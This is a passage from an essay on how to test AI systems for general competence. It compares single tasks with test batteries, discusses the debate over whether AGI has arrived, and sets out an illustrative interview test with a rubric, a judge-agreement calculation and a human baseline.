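McPherson thinks a single pass-or-fail task is the wrong kind of test, because general intelligence includes adapting to situations nobody foresaw, and a system's performance on one task can't show whether it would adapt to others. A set of many tasks can test this directly if neither the system nor its builders have seen them before. Researchers can then check statistically whether scores on the set predict success on later tasks.

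McPherson compares the two approaches on twelve criteria taken from Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter:

| Criterion | Question it asks | Single pass-or-fail task | Battery of unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does it measure general intelligence? | No, since one task can't show adaptation | Yes, and statistics can confirm it |
| Informativeness | Does it show small improvements? | No | Yes, through a numerical score |
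| Range | How wide a span of ability does it cover? | No scale at all | From one task solved to all of them |
| Generality | Can any kind of agent usefully take it? | No | Yes, with suitable tasks |
| Dynamism | Does it test learning? | Hardly, because "fail" teaches little | Yes |
| Bias | Does it favor one kind of agent? | Favors humanlike ones | Designers can state what knowledge they assume |
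| Fundamentalism | Will it survive new ideas about intelligence? | No | It can change with them |
| Formality | Is it mathematically precise? | No | It can be |
| Objectiveness | Is it free of personal judgment? | No | Yes |
| Completeness | Are the rules fully defined? | No | They can be |
| Universality | Does it go beyond human interests? | No | It can |
| Practicality | Is it quick, cheap and automatic? | No | Yes |

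A score of twelve to nothing should make a reader a little suspicious. Several criteria overlap, so a battery that software can grade will do well on formality, objectiveness, completeness and practicality at once. McPherson also compares single-task tests as people have proposed them with batteries as someone could design them. The two real batteries in the paper are much weaker tests of breadth. One consists of primary-school mathematics problems. The other, ARC, by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists entirely of puzzles about colored grids, though each puzzle may be new to the system.

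Some of the tests that do worse in this comparison don't fit the label either. Nilsson's employment test scores a system by the percentage of human jobs it can do, so it covers a huge variety of work. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, the agent knows in advance which ingredients are in the room and must pass any test that can be made from them.

McPherson's point about validity still holds. It applies fully to the quantum gravity test and to a single week in a call center, but less to a conversation in which the judge can change the task. A judge who teaches the system a card game, then asks it to settle a quarrel between neighbors, then has it find the flaw in a bus timetable is giving it a small battery of tests that is newer than any in print.

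Judges have habits, so they don't choose which abilities to test at random. Suppose general competence has ten parts and a system lacks one. A judge who tested five parts chosen at random would have a 50% chance of testing the missing one. But in most of Jones and Bergen's games the judges made small talk, which could miss the same gap every time. A battery that covers all ten parts will always test the missing one, though no battery can find a weakness in an ability its designers left out.

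A sensible compromise is for the organizers to set the areas every judge must cover, such as learning a rule, planning, arithmetic and other people's motives, and to let each judge invent the questions.

### "A Definition of AGI" as a battery

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the most detailed list of areas. They take it from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The battery covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many of the points a judge could test by typing to the system in one sitting.

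| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Within reach of a typed chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
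| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **55** |

The estimate is generous, since some of the reasoning and retrieval tasks use pictures. Even so, it shows a serious weakness of typed conversation as a test. GPT-5 earned 45 of the 55 points that a chat can assess, or 82%, but only 12 of the other 45, or 27%. These scores are from 2025, and current models would presumably do better, but tests that rely on typed text still can't measure the abilities covered by those other 45 points.

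Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area masks a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can keep a huge amount of text in its working memory. This looks like remembering, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. If the aim is to measure competence, though, a system shouldn't lose credit for using a workaround that works.

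This battery lacks some of the virtues McPherson hoped for. People grade much of it by hand and may reach different totals, because it is a list of tasks with examples rather than an automatic exam. It weights its parts equally, but others could reasonably choose different weights. The total can also mislead, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

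Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing when a machine takes them. A child's vocabulary helps predict other abilities because people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others. Psychologists have long studied this pattern, which they call general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that researchers have debated the generality of AI largely without reference to their work. It also cites Chollet's argument that developers can make a system skilled at a task with enough training data, without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

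Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, a judge who hears a machine discuss a sonnet brilliantly can't assume that it could also plan a trip, although that would be a fairly safe assumption about a person. Hendrycks and colleagues mention evidence that many AI abilities rise together as developers use more computing power for training. A more capable model is therefore likely to be better at most things, but it could still excel in most areas and be hopeless in one.

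### Does a correct answer show how the system found it?

A battery and a conversation have a problem in common, according to Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Both look at success, and success doesn't reveal the method behind it. People who treat a pass as proof are reasoning like this:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
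2. This system passed the test.
3. Therefore, it has general intelligence.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could have produced the pass. For example, a student with a perfect score may have had the answer key.

Roitblat shows how this could happen with ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Developers could generate the possible patterns and pay people to label each with its rule. A program that looked up the labels would then get the puzzles right, but the people would have done all the reasoning.

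A checkerboard puzzle shows why the method matters. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. Someone with more insight would notice that each domino covers one red and one black square, but the removed corners are the same color, which leaves 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other. Both methods give the correct answer, "no", but only the insight settles the question for a board of any size.

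A judge can often tell such methods apart without looking inside the machine by changing the question, which is the best answer to Roitblat's argument. If the judge removes two *neighboring* corners instead, the dominoes fit, with three along the shortened row and four along each of the others. A system that had memorized "no" would get this wrong. If the judge asks about a board with a thousand squares on each side, a system that tries every arrangement will never finish.

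Roitblat is right that a pass can't prove general intelligence, but it can be strong evidence if the other explanations are unlikely. Roitblat seems to accept something close to this by calling for careful experiments to test whether a competence is general.

Roitblat's other main argument is that a language model's success depends mostly on people. The paper lists 17 human contributions, from the training data to the prompt, and only one by the machine, which adjusts its own parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". The objection is fair when a developer simplifies a hard problem until a program can solve it, as when one engineer turned open-ended visual puzzles into a choice between two pictures. It is less convincing as a general objection, because people credit a writer for an essay even though evolution and schools supplied most of what the writer needed.

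Roitblat also thought current models could repeat known solutions to problems that need insight but couldn't find new ones. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are strong evidence against this, although people chose the most famous of those problems.

### The argument from breadth

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen), who declared in a *Nature* commentary that AGI had arrived, take nearly the opposite view of evidence. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They want the same standard for machines. They accept that no single test is decisive, "but evidence accumulates".

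Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that the commentary asks for breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It sorts the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
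- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

The four say that leading models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since very few people reach it. By that standard, the Altman–Deutsch test and Mikhaylovskiy's theory test require far too much. A good score in a short imitation game is only the lowest level of evidence, which seems about right.

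In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that when we judge a person by their conversation, we already know that a human brain produced it, and that this knowledge is relevant evidence, not a bias. He compares this to recognizing fruit. A glance is enough in a grocery store, but not if many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

Suppose a good conversation has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of general competence. An observer might already be 99.9% sure that a stranger has general competence, and the conversation raises this to 99.97%. For a machine that starts at 20%, the same conversation raises it only to 43%. The commentary is right that people never demand stronger evidence from each other, but that is mainly because they are already almost sure of each other's competence.

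In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two similar black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

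That depends on what counts as an explanation, and the original Lovelace test had the same problem. Someone can know that a model predicts text without knowing whether it can find the flaw in a bus timetable. Leon Bergen says that researchers don't have a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's reply may still be a good reason to doubt that the models *understand* anything, but it doesn't show that their competence is narrow.

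The reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus has more direct consequences for testing. The longer version Marcus published, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that similar behavior can come from very different processes. It cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, but nobody concluded that pigeons were good at general abstract reasoning. It also describes a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

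A judge can look for this difference by asking a question that the available facts don't settle. The rest of their case has held up less well. They play down AI's mathematical results because some of the problems it had solved were merely obscure, but that description doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. They also point out that Eugene Goostman exploited gullible judges, but a program from 2014 is poor evidence about the models the commentary discusses.

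Other critics objected to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so AI partly has it and partly lacks it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, roughly the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thought that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. The commentary's answer is that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question.

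Much of this disagreement is about intelligence or understanding, which a test of general competence doesn't have to settle. For competence, a system's method matters because it affects how the system will handle unfamiliar tasks. Breadth is therefore good evidence when the builders didn't prepare for the tasks. High scores on famous exams are much weaker evidence, however many subjects they cover.

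### A specimen test

Nobody has run the illustrative test below, and all of its results are invented. Its main question is "Tell me about a problem you met and how you solved it."

A language model could answer the question with a made-up anecdote, so the candidate first spends an hour on a real task while software logs everything the candidate opens and writes. In one version, the candidate receives the booking folder for a village hall and the instruction "Get Saturday ready." Nobody tells it that a choir and a children's party have both booked the main hall for 3 p.m.

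The folder contains enough information to resolve the clash. The party has 34 guests, and the invitations have gone out. The choir has 18 singers, needs two hours and has to finish by 7. There is also a small room that holds 20. A good candidate might say that it noticed the clash, considered moving the party, saw that 34 people wouldn't fit in the small room, and moved the choir there.

The judge then follows up:

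- What did you consider first, and why did you drop it?
- Which facts made your solution work?
- The small room flooded last night. What would you do now?
- Will the choir's leader mind?

The flood means the candidate has to find a new solution. Another group has the main hall until 3, the party ends at 4:30, and clearing up takes half an hour, so the choir can sing there from 5 to 7. The folder doesn't contain the answer to the last question, and a good candidate will say so and offer to ask the leader.

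Each candidate does this in three settings, which the organizers draw at random from a sealed list of 20. The settings should be as different from one another as possible. One might involve a cake that keeps collapsing, another a series of angry letters between neighbors, and a third plant measurements from a greenhouse with a faulty thermometer. Each setting has its own hidden problem, changed condition and unanswerable question.

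The rubric gives one point for each of these, for a maximum of 15 over the three settings:

1. **A real problem.** The log and the folder confirm that the problem existed.
2. **A true story.** The steps happened in the order the candidate gives, including any idea it says it rejected.
3. **A reason.** The candidate names the facts that made the solution work.
4. **A new solution.** Its answer to the changed condition would work.
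5. **An admitted gap.** It recognizes the question that the material can't answer.

### Two judges and a human baseline

One judge conducts the interview. That judge and a colleague then score the same transcript and log without talking to each other. Before the real test, the organizers should find out how well the two agree. Suppose they both grade 50 practice candidates:

| | Second judge: pass | Second judge: fail |
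|---|---|---|
| **First judge: pass** | 24 | 6 |
| **First judge: fail** | 4 | 16 |

They agree on 40 of 50 candidates, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both judges pass more than half of the candidates. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first judge passes 60% of candidates and the second passes 56%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass a candidate 33.6% of the time (0.60 × 0.56) and both fail one 17.6% of the time (0.40 × 0.44), so *p*ₑ is 51.2%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.59. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A kappa of 0.59 is low enough that the judges should discuss where they differed and make the rubric clearer before anyone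 relies on their verdicts.

The correction for chance can be large. If two lenient judges both passed 40 of 50 candidates and each passed a different five of the remaining 10, they would also agree 80% of the time. But each would have passed 90% of candidates, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

AI judges risk agreeing with each other while being wrong. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models tried to tell whether spoken dialogues involved a machine. They averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people, and several labeled most dialogues as human. Two such judges would agree very often, but their agreement would show only that they apply a rule in the same way, not that the rule is a good one.

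It helps to check judges on conversations where the right answer is known. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) does this for the imitation game by turning 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts into a fixed exam for automated judges. The organizers of the specimen test could do the same by secretly altering the log in some sessions so that the story no longer matches it.

The human baseline comes from ordinary adults who get the same hour, folders and tools. People don't always pass tests that seem easy for them. According to *Who are you?*, judges in an earlier two-party imitation game recognized real people as human only 66% of the time, so a machine would have needed a score of only 66% to match people there.

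Suppose that 45 of the 60 adults who take the specimen test score at least 9 points and solve the changed problem in at least two settings. The organizers make that the pass mark, so 75% of adults pass. If 5% of narrow systems also pass, the likelihood ratio is 15. A pass would raise an observer's probability that a system is general from 20% to 79%, and a failure would lower it to about 6%.

### What each rule would catch

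The 5% depends on which narrow systems people build, and each rule stops some of them:

| Rule | Narrow system it catches | Narrow system it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The problem must be real | A storyteller that invents a touching anecdote | A calendar program that finds double bookings |
| The story must match the log | A model that writes a typical tale of false starts and sudden insight | A search program that keeps an accurate log |
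| The candidate must give the reason | A scheduler that tries every arrangement and can't say which facts mattered | A fluent explainer that works out a reason afterward |
| The changed condition needs a new solution | A system with a stored answer | A scheduler that simply runs again with one room fewer |
| The candidate must admit a gap | A chatbot that bluffs | A chatbot trained to sound unsure about people's feelings |
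| Three unlike settings | A scheduler, however good | A bundle of specialists that happens to cover all three |
| Two judges | A charming program that won over one of them | A charming program that wins over both |

The scheduler could earn most of the points on the village hall task, including the one for the changed condition, because it can treat the flood as another constraint. It would probably score nothing on the collapsing cake task. Changing a condition within a task is a good way to detect memorized answers, but only changing the subject can reveal that a system is competent in just one area.

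The requirement for a true story is also limited, because a candidate could compose a post-hoc account from its own log that would match the log perfectly. People often give post-hoc accounts as well, so the rubric gives only one point in five for a true story.

A bundle of specialists is the hardest narrow system to detect. If the sealed list leaked, or someone guessed the kinds of problem on it, developers could prepare a specialist for each kind. The organizers could make this much harder by asking someone outside the field, such as a nurse or a stage manager, to write one of the three settings on the morning of the test. The organizers would have to try it on a few adults that morning to make sure it could be solved.
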